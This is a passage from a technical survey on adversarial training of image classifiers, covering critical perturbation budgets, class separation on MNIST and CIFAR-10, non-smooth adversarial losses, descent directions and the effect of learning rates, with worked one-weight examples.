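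A short derivation, which is not in their paper, gives a threshold without the weights. Take binary logistic regression with no bias term, and labels yᵢ of +1 or −1. The adversarial loss is the average of log(1 + exp(−yᵢwᵀxᵢ + ε‖w‖*)), which is convex in w. Let v be the average of yᵢxᵢ over the data. Since log(1 + exp(z)) has slope 1/2 at z = 0, moving from w = 0 in a direction u changes the loss at the rate

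½ ( ε‖u‖* − uᵀv )

For a convex function, zero is a minimum exactly when this rate is non-negative in every direction. By the definition of the dual norm, the largest value of uᵀv among directions with ‖u‖* = 1 is ‖v‖, so zero weights are optimal exactly when ε ≥ ‖v‖. If the two classes are equally common, v is half the difference between the class means, and the threshold ‖v‖ is half the distance between them. The formula agrees with the one-weight model, whose single example has x = 1 and y = −1, so v = −1 and the threshold is 1.

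The same calculation corrects the theorem for more classes. With K equally common classes, zero weights are optimal exactly when a single point lies within ε of every class mean. The attacker can then make all the means coincide by shifting every example in a class by the same amount, so the loss on the shifted data has zero gradient at zero weights. Because the classes are equally common, adding bias terms does not change this condition.

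A classifier can still be accurate at budgets above this threshold, even though a constant answer minimises the loss there. Suppose nine of every ten positive examples sit at x = 1 and the tenth at x = −9, with the negative examples mirrored. Both class means are zero, so a weight of zero minimises the logistic loss even without an attacker. But a classifier that answers with the sign of x is right on 90% of examples, and it stays right on those examples at a budget of 0.5. The outliers are few, but they are so far from zero that every non-zero weight increases the loss.

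The theorem does not hold for deep networks, as Liu and colleagues note, because a deep network's loss is not convex in its weights. A deep network can also separate classes that have the same mean. The limit on such a network depends on its capacity and on the distances between individual examples, and is hard to infer from the class means.

### Slow learning just below the limit

A training run can appear to be failing when the budget is slightly below the limit. In the one-weight model, the adversarial loss has a slope of (1 − ε)/2 just to the left of zero, the side with the lower losses. The slope is 0.5 with no attacker (ε = 0) and 0.05 at ε = 0.9, so at the same learning rate the weight initially moves ten times more slowly.

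At ε = 0.9, the attacker shrinks the input from 1 to 0.1, so the weight has to move ten times as far to reach any given loss. The gradient at that loss is also ten times smaller. With small steps, the two effects multiply, and training needs about 1/(1 − ε)² times as many updates as standard training, or a hundred times as many at ε = 0.9. An experimenter who stopped after the usual number of updates would see a loss still near log 2 and might conclude that the model could not learn.

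At ε = 1, the slope to the left of θ = 0 is zero, so every negative weight has the same loss as θ = 0. Above 1, θ = 0 is the only minimum, as on the earlier curve for a budget of 1.2. Training logs look almost the same for budgets of 0.99 and 1.01, although a perfect robust classifier exists at 0.99 and not at 1.01. The one-weight model is too simple to predict the budget at which a deep network will stall, but it shows that a plateau near chance level, such as the one in the failed MNIST runs, does not prove that the task is impossible.

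### A much smaller critical budget

Some work on critical budgets concerns a different threshold, at which adversarial training stops behaving like standard training. In *Phase Transition from Clean Training to Adversarial Training*, Xing, Song and Cheng (2022) study linear regression, where the model predicts a number instead of a class. The input has d independent standard normal coordinates, the target is θ₀ᵀx plus noise, and the training set has n examples. They find a critical l2 budget of order √(d/n).

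This quantity has a familiar meaning in statistics. An estimate of θ₀ from n examples misses the truth by a distance of about √(d/n), up to a constant. With a much smaller budget, the attack shifts the weights by less than the accident of which examples were drawn, at every step of training. With a much larger one, the outcome depends on how d grows relative to n:

- If d/n stays above some positive value, the weights that minimise the adversarial loss shrink to zero, and the model predicts zero for every input.
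- If d/n goes to zero, the best weights differ from the standard ones by many standard errors, but they need not be anywhere near zero.

Only the case of shrinking weights gives a constant answer. In that case √(d/n) does not shrink, so a budget far above it is also very large compared with θ₀. The earlier derivation also applies to squared loss. With unlimited data, it shows that zero weights are optimal exactly when ε is at least ‖θ₀‖ divided by the average size of the target. If ‖θ₀‖ and the noise variance are both 1, this threshold is about 0.89. With 10 coordinates and 100,000 examples, √(d/n) is 0.01, nearly ninety times smaller.

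For deep networks, Xing and colleagues compare losses instead of weights. They define the critical budget as the largest ε at which the adversarial loss on the training data is no higher than the clean test loss of a network given standard training. On CIFAR-10, that clean test loss was 0.184. The adversarial training loss of an 18-layer residual network was 0.180 at 0.5/255, 0.215 at 1/255 and 0.341 at 2/255, so the critical budget is about 0.5/255, a sixteenth of the usual 8/255.

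Adversarial training can still work above the critical budget of 0.5/255. In the same experiment, the network trained at four times that budget, 2/255, still classified 81% of attacked test images correctly. The critical budget also depends on the size of the training set. With 10,000 CIFAR-10 images instead of 50,000, it rises to 3.3/255, partly because a standard network trained on fewer images has a higher test loss, which makes the criterion easier to meet. This rise does not mean that robustness is easier to learn from less data. Xing and colleagues call the critical budget a diagnosis and warn against using it to choose a training budget. Exceeding it means that results about standard training may no longer apply, but does not determine whether a good robust classifier exists.

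### How far apart the images are

To find out where overlap starts in real data, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the l-infinity distance from each training image to the nearest training image of another class. They left out a handful of duplicates and very noisy images. The attacker cannot merge any two images of different classes while the budget is below half the smallest such distance:

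| Dataset | Usual budget | Smallest distance | Half of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.737 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.212 | 0.106 (27/255) |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 0.094 | 0.047 (12/255) |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 (23/255) |

(Yang and colleagues themselves list a budget of 0.1 for MNIST.)

They also prove that if classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier has perfect robust accuracy at a budget of r. This classifier picks the class whose nearest member is closest to the input. After an attack of size r, an image is still within r of its own class and at least 2r − r = r from every other. At any smaller budget, its own class is strictly closer, so multiplying the differences in distance by a large enough constant gives scores with arbitrarily low cross-entropy.

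Shaeiri and colleagues could not reduce the training loss at perturbation budgets above about 0.35 on MNIST and 16/255 on CIFAR-10. Both budgets are below the distances at which images from different classes start to merge, so overlap between the classes cannot explain why training began to fail there.

An MNIST budget of 0.4 is slightly above 0.369, so at least one pair of training images merges, but the smallest distance does not show how many pairs do. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) examines a network from earlier work that provably classifies 87% of MNIST test images correctly under every l-infinity change of up to 0.4. This is better evidence than any PGD score that a good solution exists at 0.4, because a proof does not depend on the strength of an attack.

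Separation proves less about test accuracy and about networks of ordinary size. The classifier in the proof stores the whole training set, and a 20-layer network may be unable to represent such a classifier. Yang and colleagues also note that their theorem concerns the full distribution of images, whereas their measurements cover only the samples in the datasets. Those samples include test images, whose smallest distance to a training image of another class was 0.812 on MNIST and 0.220 on CIFAR-10.

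*Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) describes samples that are far from every other class but even farther from the rest of their own. A rule that picks the nearest class misclassifies such a test image even without an attack. Clean and robust accuracy on new images can therefore be poor even when the classes are far apart.

Bhagoji and colleagues compared their lower bounds with the errors of robustly trained networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The gap widened as the budget grew, most of all on CIFAR-10. Overlap explains the lower bound but not the gap. The gap combines the effects of poor optimisation, limited capacity and poor generalisation, which the comparison cannot separate.

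### Images that change class for people

Pixel distance does not measure whether altering an image has changed what it shows. Tramèr and colleagues tested for such changes on MNIST. For each of 100 test digits, their algorithm searched for a similar training digit of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and then altered the test digit to be closer to it within the budget. They also altered digits by hand. They counted an attempt as successful if at least 70% of the human labellers agreed on a new label.

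| l-infinity budget | Algorithm | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Even the usual MNIST budget contains images that people would label differently from the original. At 0.4, the certified network agreed with the human labellers on only 60% of the images made by the algorithm and 12% of those made by hand. It kept the original label, as the min-max objective requires for every image within the budget, but at 0.4 that label is often wrong.

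On CIFAR-10 the evidence is more informal. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) judge from example images that changes of 8/255 are imperceptible, that some changes of 16/255 partly alter what a picture shows, and that changes of 32/255 flip the label in many cases. Attacks computed from an adversarially trained network tend to add features of another class, while attacks on a standardly trained network leave the object recognisable. In the paper's *Supplementary Material*, they treat only 4/255 as safe on SVHN, because many SVHN images have low contrast and small changes are noticeable.

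Addepalli and colleagues argue that such images make the training objective conflict with itself. In their example, a frog looks partly like a deer after a change of 16/255, but the model is still trained to answer "frog". They link this conflict to the drop in clean accuracy, which for ordinary PGD training went from 81.1% at a training budget of 8/255 to 64.9% at 16/255.

Two training requirements strictly conflict only if the attacker can reach the same image from, say, a frog and a deer. According to the distances Yang and colleagues measured, no two CIFAR-10 training images of different classes are close enough for this at 16/255, so a sufficiently flexible function could satisfy every requirement. But a network learns general features of deer, and it has to make an exception for each frog to which the attacker has added some of these features. These exceptions make the function harder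 to learn and probably worse on new images, but they do not make a constant answer optimal.

TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, minimises the clean loss plus a penalty for predictions that change under attack. Addepalli and colleagues used it to train the same network at two budgets, 8/255 and 16/255, and tested both versions against a strong gradient attack at 16/255. The version trained at 16/255 had a robust accuracy of 10.1%, while the one trained at 8/255 had 19.3%. So the network could have had weights that resisted the larger changes better, but training directly on those changes did not find them.

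## Non-smooth points and gradients that do not vanish

One explanation of why training misses good weights is that the adversarial loss, which is the highest loss within the perturbation budget, can have corners (non-smooth points). These can occur even when the network's loss on each fixed input is a smooth function of the weights, because the worst input may switch abruptly as the weights change. The gradient of the adversarial loss jumps at a corner, and a larger budget allows larger jumps.

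### How a maximum creates a corner

Suppose the attacker had only two altered inputs to choose from. The loss on each input, plotted against a single weight, is a smooth curve, and the attacker always picks the input with the higher loss. Where the curves cross, the attacker switches inputs and the adversarial loss takes on the slope of the other curve, which creates a corner unless the two slopes are equal. With a continuous range of inputs, the worst one often changes gradually as the weights change, and then there is no corner.

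The one-weight model has a corner at θ = 0 because the worst input switches there from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. For any fixed input x′, the slope of log(1 + exp(θx′)) at θ = 0 is x′/2, so changing the input by 2ε makes the slope jump by ε.

How much a corner hinders gradient descent depends on the slopes on either side. With a budget of 0.6, both slopes are positive, so gradient descent moves left on both sides and passes through the corner. With a budget of 1.2, the slope is −0.1 on the left and 1.1 on the right, and the corner is the minimum. At a small constant learning rate η, a step from just right of zero moves the weight left by 1.1η, and eleven steps of 0.1η bring it back. This cycle repeats forever, so the weight stays very close to its best possible value while the gradient never falls below 0.1 in size. Large gradients at the end of training therefore don't necessarily mean the weights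 are bad.

For general models, Liu and colleagues describe the adversarial loss as having a non-smooth point at θ₁ if some weight settings arbitrarily close to θ₁ have a worst input at least a fixed distance from the worst input at θ₁. They also assume that different inputs give different weight gradients. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper objected that this seems to assume the conclusion. It isn't circular, because the assumption concerns the plain loss at two fixed inputs, while the conclusion concerns the adversarial loss at two nearby weight settings. But the assumption can fail. If a layer stays dead under every allowed attack, all inputs give the same weight gradient, and switching between them creates no corner.

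### How far the gradient can jump

To limit the size of the jumps, Liu and colleagues assume that the plain loss is smooth. Write ℓ(θ, x) for the loss on one example, leaving out the label. They assume that there are constants, here called G, M and C, for which the following holds at all weights and inputs:

|ℓ(θ₁, x) − ℓ(θ₂, x)| ≤ G‖θ₁ − θ₂‖

‖∇θℓ(θ₁, x) − ∇θℓ(θ₂, x)‖ ≤ M‖θ₁ − θ₂‖

‖∇θℓ(θ, x₁) − ∇θℓ(θ, x₂)‖ ≤ C‖x₁ − x₂‖

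G limits how fast the loss changes with the weights. M limits how fast the weight gradient changes with the weights, and C limits how fast that gradient changes with the input, where the attacker's norm defines the distance between inputs.

Their Proposition 2 shows how much of this smoothness the adversarial loss keeps. Let x₁ be the worst input at weights θ₁ and x₂ the worst input at θ₂, and suppose the adversarial loss is higher at θ₂. Since x₁ is the worst input at θ₁, x₂ gives a loss there that is no higher. The difference between the two adversarial losses is therefore at most ℓ(θ₂, x₂) − ℓ(θ₁, x₂), which is at most G‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ because the input is the same in both terms. If the adversarial loss is higher at θ₁, the same argument works with the roles reversed. The adversarial loss itself is therefore continuous in the weights, and its slope is at most G.

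The gradient behaves differently. By Danskin's theorem, the gradient of the adversarial loss is ∇θℓ(θ₁, x₁) at the first weight setting and ∇θℓ(θ₂, x₂) at the second. Moving from one to the other takes two changes:

1. Change the weights from θ₁ to θ₂ and keep the input x₁. The gradient changes by at most M‖θ₁ − θ₂‖.
2. Keep the weights θ₂ and change the input from x₁ to x₂. The gradient changes by at most C‖x₁ − x₂‖. Both inputs lie within ε of the original, so they are at most 2ε apart, and the change is at most 2εC.

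Averaging over the training examples preserves these limits, which gives

‖∇Lε(θ₁) − ∇Lε(θ₂)‖ ≤ M‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + 2εC

As the two weight settings approach each other, the first term shrinks to zero but the second stays at 2εC. The inequality therefore allows the gradient to change abruptly between almost identical weight settings. Liu and colleagues call this gradient scattering.

In the one-weight model, the limit is about 2.2ε, more than twice the size of the only jump, which is ε and occurs at θ = 0. The limit is this large because C has to hold for every weight and input, and its smallest valid value over the whole model is about 1.1. At θ = 0, the weight gradient changes by half as much as the input, so C = 1/2 would be enough there and would give a limit of exactly ε. The inequality also permits a jump at any other θ, but for positive θ the worst input is always 1 + ε and the gradient never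 jumps.

The same reviewer pointed out that Proposition 2 implies corners only if its limit can be reached. Liu and colleagues state that it can, in the worst case, when the two worst inputs lie at opposite ends of the allowed range. This establishes that corners are possible for some loss function, but not how often a trained network's worst inputs switch, how far they move or how much the gradient changes when they do.

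### Networks with ReLUs

The second assumption fails for a ReLU network because the ReLU's kink makes the weight gradient jump, even without an attacker. Smooth activations such as sigmoid and tanh avoid this problem. Even with these, a network with several layers multiplies weights together, so no single M works for weights of unlimited size. The assumptions therefore make sense only if training stays in a bounded region.

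For ReLU networks, Liu and colleagues add a constant D₁ to the limit on gradient changes caused by the weights and a constant D₂ to the limit on changes caused by the input. Both constants allow for the jumps at kinks. The two-step argument then gives

‖∇Lε(θ₁) − ∇Lε(θ₂)‖ ≤ M‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + 2εC + D₁ + D₂

One reviewer of Liu and colleagues' paper wrote that their theory does not explain gradient scattering in ReLU networks. The extended inequality only partly resolves this objection, because its limit still rises with ε but now includes jumps unrelated to the attack. If D₁ and D₂ are much larger than 2εC, raising the budget hardly changes the limit. Nobody has estimated these constants for the networks in the experiments.

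### From jumps to gradients that persist

Theorem 2 of Liu and colleagues uses Proposition 2 to ask how large the gradients can remain over a long run of SGD. It has four premises, the last of them implicit:

- the plain loss satisfies the three smoothness assumptions;
- the batch gradient equals the full gradient on average, and its variance σ² is bounded;
- the learning rate is constant and equal to 1/(M√T), where T is the number of updates;
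- the attack finds the true worst input every time.

The proof follows a single update. Let g be the full gradient of the adversarial loss at the current weights and ĝ the gradient from the batch. If the gradient stayed equal to g throughout the step, the loss would change by −η times the inner product of ĝ and g. Proposition 2 limits how far the gradient can move away from g along the way. Gradual changes add at most ½η²M‖ĝ‖² to the loss, and jumps add at most 2εCη‖ĝ‖. Averaging over batches then gives

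average change in loss ≤ −½η‖g‖² + 2εCη‖g‖ + ½η²Mσ²

The first term is the guaranteed progress, and the second is the most that the jumps can undo. The first is larger only if ‖g‖ is larger than 4εC. At smaller gradients, this argument doesn't guarantee that the updates keep lowering the loss. The third term comes from batch noise, and it shrinks in longer runs because the learning rate falls as T grows.

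The loss can't fall below its minimum, so the sum of the progress terms can't grow without limit. In the limit of a long run, the average of ½‖g‖² − 2εC‖g‖ over all updates is therefore at most zero. This expression is large when the gradient is large and never below −2ε²C², so large gradients must be rare. Liu and colleagues conclude that, for any γ ≥ 2, the probability that ‖g‖ exceeds γεC at a randomly chosen update is below 4/(γ² − 2γ + 4).

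That formula contains an algebra slip. Rearranging the last inequality in their proof gives 4/(γ − 2)² instead:

| γ | 2 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published limit on the probability | 1 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.048 |
| Limit after correcting the algebra | none | 1 | 0.25 | 0.063 |

A simple case confirms the correction. If every gradient had length exactly 4εC, the average in the proof would be zero, which the proof allows. The probability that a gradient is longer than 3.9εC would then be 1, but the published formula gives a value below 0.36. Theorem 2 therefore does not constrain gradients of length up to 4εC. One reviewer of the paper by Liu and colleagues had looked through the proofs and found nothing wrong. The qualitative conclusion still holds, since very large gradients must still be rare and the threshold for "very large" still scales with the budget.

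### What the theorem leaves unproved

Both versions of the formula are upper limits on how often large gradients occur. The proof shows only that this limit rises with ε, although Liu and colleagues write that the probability of a large gradient itself "increases quadratically" with ε, and one reviewer summarised the theorem in the same way. The limit can rise even when the gradients go to zero. In the one-weight model at a budget of 0.6, for example, the theorem allows lasting gradients, but the actual gradient vanishes as θ becomes more negative. Proving that a larger budget causes larger gradients would require a lower limit that grows with ε.

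The proof also replaces the average length of the batch gradient, E‖ĝ‖, with the length of the full gradient, ‖g‖. The average length of a noisy vector is never smaller than the length of its average, so this step understates the damage from jumps. The mismatch is worst late in training, when batch noise can be much larger than the full gradient. Using the safe limit E‖ĝ‖ ≤ ‖g‖ + σ instead and carrying it through the proof gives a probability of at most

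4(1 + σ/(εC)) / (γ − 2)²

If σ equals εC, this doubles the corrected limit, to 0.125 at γ = 10. For a fixed gradient size and a small budget, the ceiling now grows in proportion to ε rather than to its square. The repaired theorem is weaker but has the same kind of conclusion.

The assumption that the attack finds the worst input is harder to satisfy. PGD may miss that input, and the batch gradient is then not an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the adversarial loss. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives an example in which the gradient at a wrongly chosen input is zero, so training stops even though the true adversarial loss could still fall. The one-weight model has such an input, x′ = 0, when the budget exceeds 1. If the attack stopped there, the weight gradient would be zero whatever the weight.

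PGD violates the premise more in some experiments than in others. Liu and colleagues retested their networks with AutoPGD, a version of PGD that chooses its own step sizes. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the error of their ResNet-18 rose only from 55.0% under the training attack to 57.3%. On MNIST at 0.4, the error of their LeNet rose from 8.6% to 15.2%. The theorem's assumption of exact worst inputs is therefore less accurate at the large MNIST budget, where the theorem would be most useful.

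Their training runs also departed from the premise about the learning rate. They used Adam on MNIST, and for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 they used SGD with momentum and cut the learning rate tenfold after 100 and 150 epochs. These networks also contain ReLUs. In the ReLU version of Theorem 2, the threshold γεC becomes γ(εC + ½D₁ + ½D₂), which stays above zero even without an attack. The theorem would therefore allow standard training to end with large gradients, but the measured gradients were almost zero. The ReLU threshold is far too loose to predict the outcome of standard training, which is the one case where it is easy to check.

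### What the measurements add

The main evidence that gradients persist at larger budgets is Liu and colleagues' measurements of batch gradients late in training, which batch noise could partly explain. They ran a separate experiment on trained networks to test whether the worst inputs also change abruptly, as the theory requires.

They chose a direction v in weight space and moved the weights a small distance a each way, to θ + av and θ − av. They then ran PGD at both points and measured the cosine similarity between the two perturbations of each training image, which is 1 when the perturbations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Because PGD starts from a random point, they averaged each measurement over four runs.

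The perturbations at the two ends remained very similar when v was a random direction, and the robust error did not change with a. When v was the direction of strongest curvature in the loss, the perturbations became much less alike and the robust error rose sharply. Liu and colleagues found the same contrast on MNIST, where they plotted the similarity only while robust accuracy on the training images stayed above 70%.

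This is good evidence that worst inputs depend strongly on the weights in some directions. It is weaker evidence that they jump, because a worst input that rotates quickly but continuously would also produce a low similarity between two points a measurable distance apart. Moving the weights in the most curved direction also damages the classifier, and a damaged classifier is likely to have different weak points. To detect a true jump, one would shrink *a* towards zero and check whether the change in the weight gradient shrinks with it. The results for random directions suggest that corners, if they are common, affect only a few of the many directions.

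### Several worst inputs at once

At a corner, training faces a further difficulty, because several inputs tie for the highest loss. Let u be a direction in which the weights might move. Danskin's theorem gives the slope of the adversarial loss on one example in that direction as

max { uᵀ∇θℓ(θ, x + δ) : δ is a worst change at θ }

The usual training step uses the gradient at only one of the tied inputs, relying on the corollary by Mądry and colleagues that any one of them is sufficient.

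*Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* gives an example in which a gradient descent step raises the adversarial loss at any learning rate. The loss is θδ, where θ is the weight and the attacker can choose any δ between −1 and 1. The attacker's best choice is the sign of θ, so the adversarial loss is |θ|. At θ = 0, every δ gives a loss of zero, so the attack can return any of them. If it returns δ = 1, the gradient is 1, and a step with learning rate η moves the weight to −η, which raises the adversarial loss from 0 to η. If the attacker's range is −ε to ε instead, the same step raises the loss by ηε², so for a fixed learning rate the increase grows with the square of the budget.

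The example also shows where the intuition behind the corollary fails. By Danskin's theorem, the adversarial loss must rise if the weights move along the gradient at a worst input. A smooth function would then fall in the opposite direction, but at a corner such as that of |θ|, the loss rises in both directions.

A related version of the theorem covers losses that are convex in the weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) states that, for these losses, the subgradients are the gradients at all the worst inputs and all weighted averages of those gradients. A subgradient is the slope of a line or plane that touches the graph without going above it. The gradient at any one worst input is therefore a valid subgradient, but stepping against a subgradient can raise the loss, as it does here.

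The loss |θ| is already at its minimum at θ = 0, but with two weights the same thing can happen away from a minimum. Suppose two inputs tie for the highest loss and their weight gradients are (3, 1) and (−1, 1). A step against the first gradient lowers the first loss at a rate of 10 but raises the second at a rate of 2, so the adversarial loss rises. A step against (0, 1) would lower both losses at a rate of 1. This vector is the shortest weighted average of the two gradients, with 1/4 of the weight on the first and 3/4 on the second.

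Latorre and colleagues' method, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), applies this idea. It collects several adversarial examples for the same input, computes the weight gradient at each, and looks for the shortest weighted average of these gradients. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), which discusses the method for language tasks, explains that this average approximates the steepest direction over the infinite set of worst inputs. Stepping against the average lowers the loss at every input in the collection, unless its length is zero, in which case no direction lowers the loss at all of them at once.

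Exact ties may be rare during real training, but near-ties can do similar harm. In the two-weight example, suppose the first loss exceeds the second by m. A step against (3, 1) with learning rate η raises the second loss by about 2η, so the adversarial loss rises whenever 2η is larger than m. A small enough learning rate prevents the rise, unless the tie is exact.

*Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, a set of lecture slides by Cevher, one of the inventors of DDi, gives direct evidence that near-ties are common. The slides compare perturbations that start from different random points around the same image. These end up clearly separated in l2 distance, yet their losses cluster around a value far above the clean loss. Mądry and colleagues had seen the same pattern in their restarts. A conflict requires many separate inputs with similar losses, but their weight gradients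 must also point in sufficiently different directions.

Latorre and colleagues found early gains with DDi on CIFAR-10 in networks with smooth activations and no batch normalisation, a setting that the theory covers. DDi was also more stable than PGD there. Wrong directions therefore measurably slow training in some networks. An ablation then restored batch normalisation, ReLUs and momentum, which the theory does not cover. PGD did better with ReLUs and batch normalisation, so correcting the directions does not yet improve the networks that people usually train. The comparison is also not evidence that wrong directions caused the failures at large budgets on MNIST.

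### When the attacker and the model chase each other

Because the worst input depends on the weights, adversarial training can fail to converge even if the attacker and the defender always choose perfectly. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, treat training as a game in which the attacker picks the best perturbations against the current model and the defender then picks the best weights against those perturbations. They prove that these alternating best responses may never settle, even for a linear classifier. The game still has exactly one pure Nash equilibrium, a pair of fixed choices from which neither side gains by deviating, and the classifier at this equilibrium is robust.

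The one-weight model shows how such a chase can arise. With a budget of 1.2 and a negative weight, the worst input is −0.2. If that input is held fixed, the best weight is positive and as large as possible. The attacker then switches to 2.2, for which the best weight is large and negative, and the cycle repeats. If the weight and the input are both zero, neither side can gain by changing its choice, but the alternating replies never reach that point. With a budget of 0.6, the attacker can choose only inputs between 0.4 and 1.6. A negative weight is best for all of them, so the chase ends at once.

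Ordinary adversarial training takes one small gradient step and then recomputes the attack, so the model doesn't respond fully to each attack. This keeps the weight in the example close to zero instead of sending it from one extreme to the other. The result of Balcan and colleagues therefore points to a possible difficulty in the structure of the problem, but it doesn't predict how PGD training will behave.

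### Training on random labels

In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested whether adversarial training converges when the training labels are replaced with random ones, so that a network can fit the data only by memorising individual images. Ordinary PGD training failed to converge, but training with the TRADES loss converged, and the network memorised the randomly labelled adversarial examples.

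Because TRADES succeeds, lack of capacity cannot explain why PGD training fails. Dong and colleagues attributed the difference to unstable gradients. When they compared weight gradients at nearby weight settings, the gradient of the PGD training loss changed more abruptly than that of TRADES. A possible reason, based on Proposition 2, is that the maximum in TRADES can create corners only in the penalty term. The clean loss does not depend on the attack, so it still contributes a gradient that varies smoothly, except at the network's own kinks.

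This comparison tests the proposed cause more directly than the late gradient norms do, because it measures how the gradient changes between nearby weights. It still doesn't isolate the effect of the corners. TRADES changes the training objective as well as the smoothness of the loss, and its clean term could help just by giving the network an easier signal at the start. Random labels also make the task hard for a different reason than a large budget does, since they remove the patterns that images of the same class share. A decisive experiment would change only how abruptly the gradient varies, keeping the labels, the budget and the rest of the objective fixed.

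## What a lower learning rate can and cannot repair

A lower learning rate η shortens each step, which stops some runs from diverging and reduces how far the weights jump back and forth across a corner in the adversarial loss. But it doesn't change where the minima of that loss are, and training needs more steps to reach them.

### The one-weight model at two learning rates

With a budget of 1.2, the adversarial loss of the one-weight model has its minimum at the corner θ = 0. The slope of the loss is 2.2/(1 + exp(−2.2θ)) for θ > 0 and −0.2/(1 + exp(0.2θ)) for θ < 0.

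Suppose gradient descent starts at θ = 1, where the slope is 1.98, with η = 0.1. The first update moves the weight to 0.80. The next five take it to 0.61, 0.44, 0.28, 0.14 and 0.01, and the seventh overshoots to −0.10. From there the weight repeats its familiar cycle of one long drop and eleven short climbs around the corner.

At η = 0.001 the same saw-tooth appears at a hundredth of the size:

| | η = 0.1 | η = 0.001 |
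|---|---|---|
| Updates needed to reach zero from θ = 1 | 7 | about 640 |
| Highest weight in the cycle | 0.005 | below 0.0001 |
| Lowest weight in the cycle | −0.106 | about −0.001 |
| Gradient right and left of zero | 1.1 and −0.1 | 1.1 and −0.1 |
| Highest loss in the cycle | 0.7038 | 0.6933 |
| Best probability on the right class, unaltered input | 52.6% | 50.03% |

A lower learning rate brings the loss closer to its minimum of 0.6931, but it does not shrink the gradients, because they depend on which side of the corner the weight is on, not on how far away it is. Someone who tracked only the gradient norm would therefore see no improvement, even after cutting the rate a hundredfold.

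The lower rate holds the weight closer to θ = 0, where the model gives the same answer for every input. That solution is useless, but no better one exists at this budget. With a budget of 0.6, the weight keeps moving left indefinitely at either rate and the model becomes robust, but the lower rate needs about a hundred times as many updates to move the weight equally far.

### Learning rates on MNIST and CIFAR-10

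The clearest test on a deep network is a learning-rate sweep by Liu and colleagues on MNIST with a perturbation budget of 0.4. They trained LeNet for 100 epochs with Adam at several constant learning rates, with the budget either constant or rising gradually from zero. With the constant budget, training was slow at the lowest rates, diverged at the highest, and worked best at 0.0001. Rising budgets gave good results over a wider range of rates.

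The pattern is similar for l2 attacks. On MNIST with an l2 budget of 4, training at a constant budget failed to converge when Adam's learning rate was 0.001. Training with a budget that rose over time was again less sensitive to the learning rate.

So a lower rate can rescue some runs. One could then suspect that the trouble is confined to the first few epochs, when the weights are still random and a long step can do lasting damage. If so, it should be enough to start with a low rate and raise it later. Liu and colleagues tried this at a constant budget of 0.4, raising the rate linearly from zero over the first ten epochs and then holding it, with five runs for each final value:

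| Final learning rate | Result of warming up the rate |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | Trains, but less well than with a rising budget |
| 0.0003 | Varies widely: some runs do well, others fail to converge |
| 0.001 | Varies widely: some runs do well, others fail to converge |

At the two higher rates, some runs learned and others with identical settings did not. Chance decided the outcome, so a single failed run is weak evidence about a given rate. Short early steps did not remove the risk of failure. Even at the rate where every step was short, the rising budget did better, so it must do something besides preventing overlong steps.

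Results from narrow networks are stronger evidence that the learning rate is not the only problem. The narrow LeNets that learned only with a rising budget used a rate of 0.0001 throughout, which was the best rate for a constant budget of 0.4. But Liu and colleagues do not report running these networks at lower rates.

They also state that tuning the learning rate did not make optimisation easier in their adversarial runs. Taken literally, this conflicts with their own sweep, in which the rate determined whether LeNet learned. The data better fit a weaker reading, that no rate they tried made training as easy at a large budget as at a small one.

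Shaeiri and colleagues' failed MNIST runs at a budget of 0.4 covered a hundredfold range of learning rates for both SGD and Adam, so cutting the rate that much does not always restore learning. But the runs lasted only 30 epochs, or about 14,000 updates. SGD moves the weights by the rate times the gradient, and gradients near the starting point are small at large budgets, so an SGD run at a rate of 0.001 may have needed more time. That explanation is less likely for Adam, which rescales its steps so that each weight can move by roughly the learning rate per update, whatever the size of the gradient. At 0.001, each weight can move by up to about 14 over 14,000 updates, far more than a network normally needs. Together the sweeps show that the workable range of rates narrows at a large budget, but not that every rate eventually fails, since Adam at 0.0001 worked for Liu and colleagues.

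Liu and colleagues recorded the large late gradients on CIFAR-10 after the ordinary schedule had already cut the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001. Corners would produce this result, as they do in the one-weight model, but so would noise between batches.

### A problem that no constant rate solves in time

Linear models allow more precise results. In *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, Feng and Paudice (2026) studied logistic regression under an l-infinity attack, trained by gradient descent on the full dataset from zero weights. They assumed that the data are robustly separable, meaning that some linear classifier gets every example right under every allowed attack. This assumption rules out budgets that would make the task impossible. The loss is also convex, so it has no bad local minima.

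Feng and Paudice prove in their Theorem 3.1 that, on any such dataset and at any constant learning rate, the loss eventually goes to zero. The direction of the weights also approaches that of the classifier with the largest robust margin, which keeps even the worst attacked input as far as possible from the decision boundary. Earlier work had proved this only for learning rates exponentially small in the number of input coordinates. Convergence to this direction can be extremely slow. In a two-example dataset that Feng and Paudice work out, the distance from it eventually shrinks like ln(ln t)/ln t after t updates, and this expression is still 0.19 when t is a million.

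By Theorem 4.2, lowering the learning rate cannot always make the loss small within a fixed number of updates. For any budget ε between 0 and 2 and any number of updates T above 64/ε, there is a robustly separable dataset on which the loss after T updates exceeds a positive constant at every learning rate, and that constant depends only on ε. If training on that dataset continues forever, the loss also rises infinitely many times.

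The dataset contains a single example of the positive class:

x = (2, 1/q, 1/q, …, 1/q), with q = 4T² and q² small coordinates

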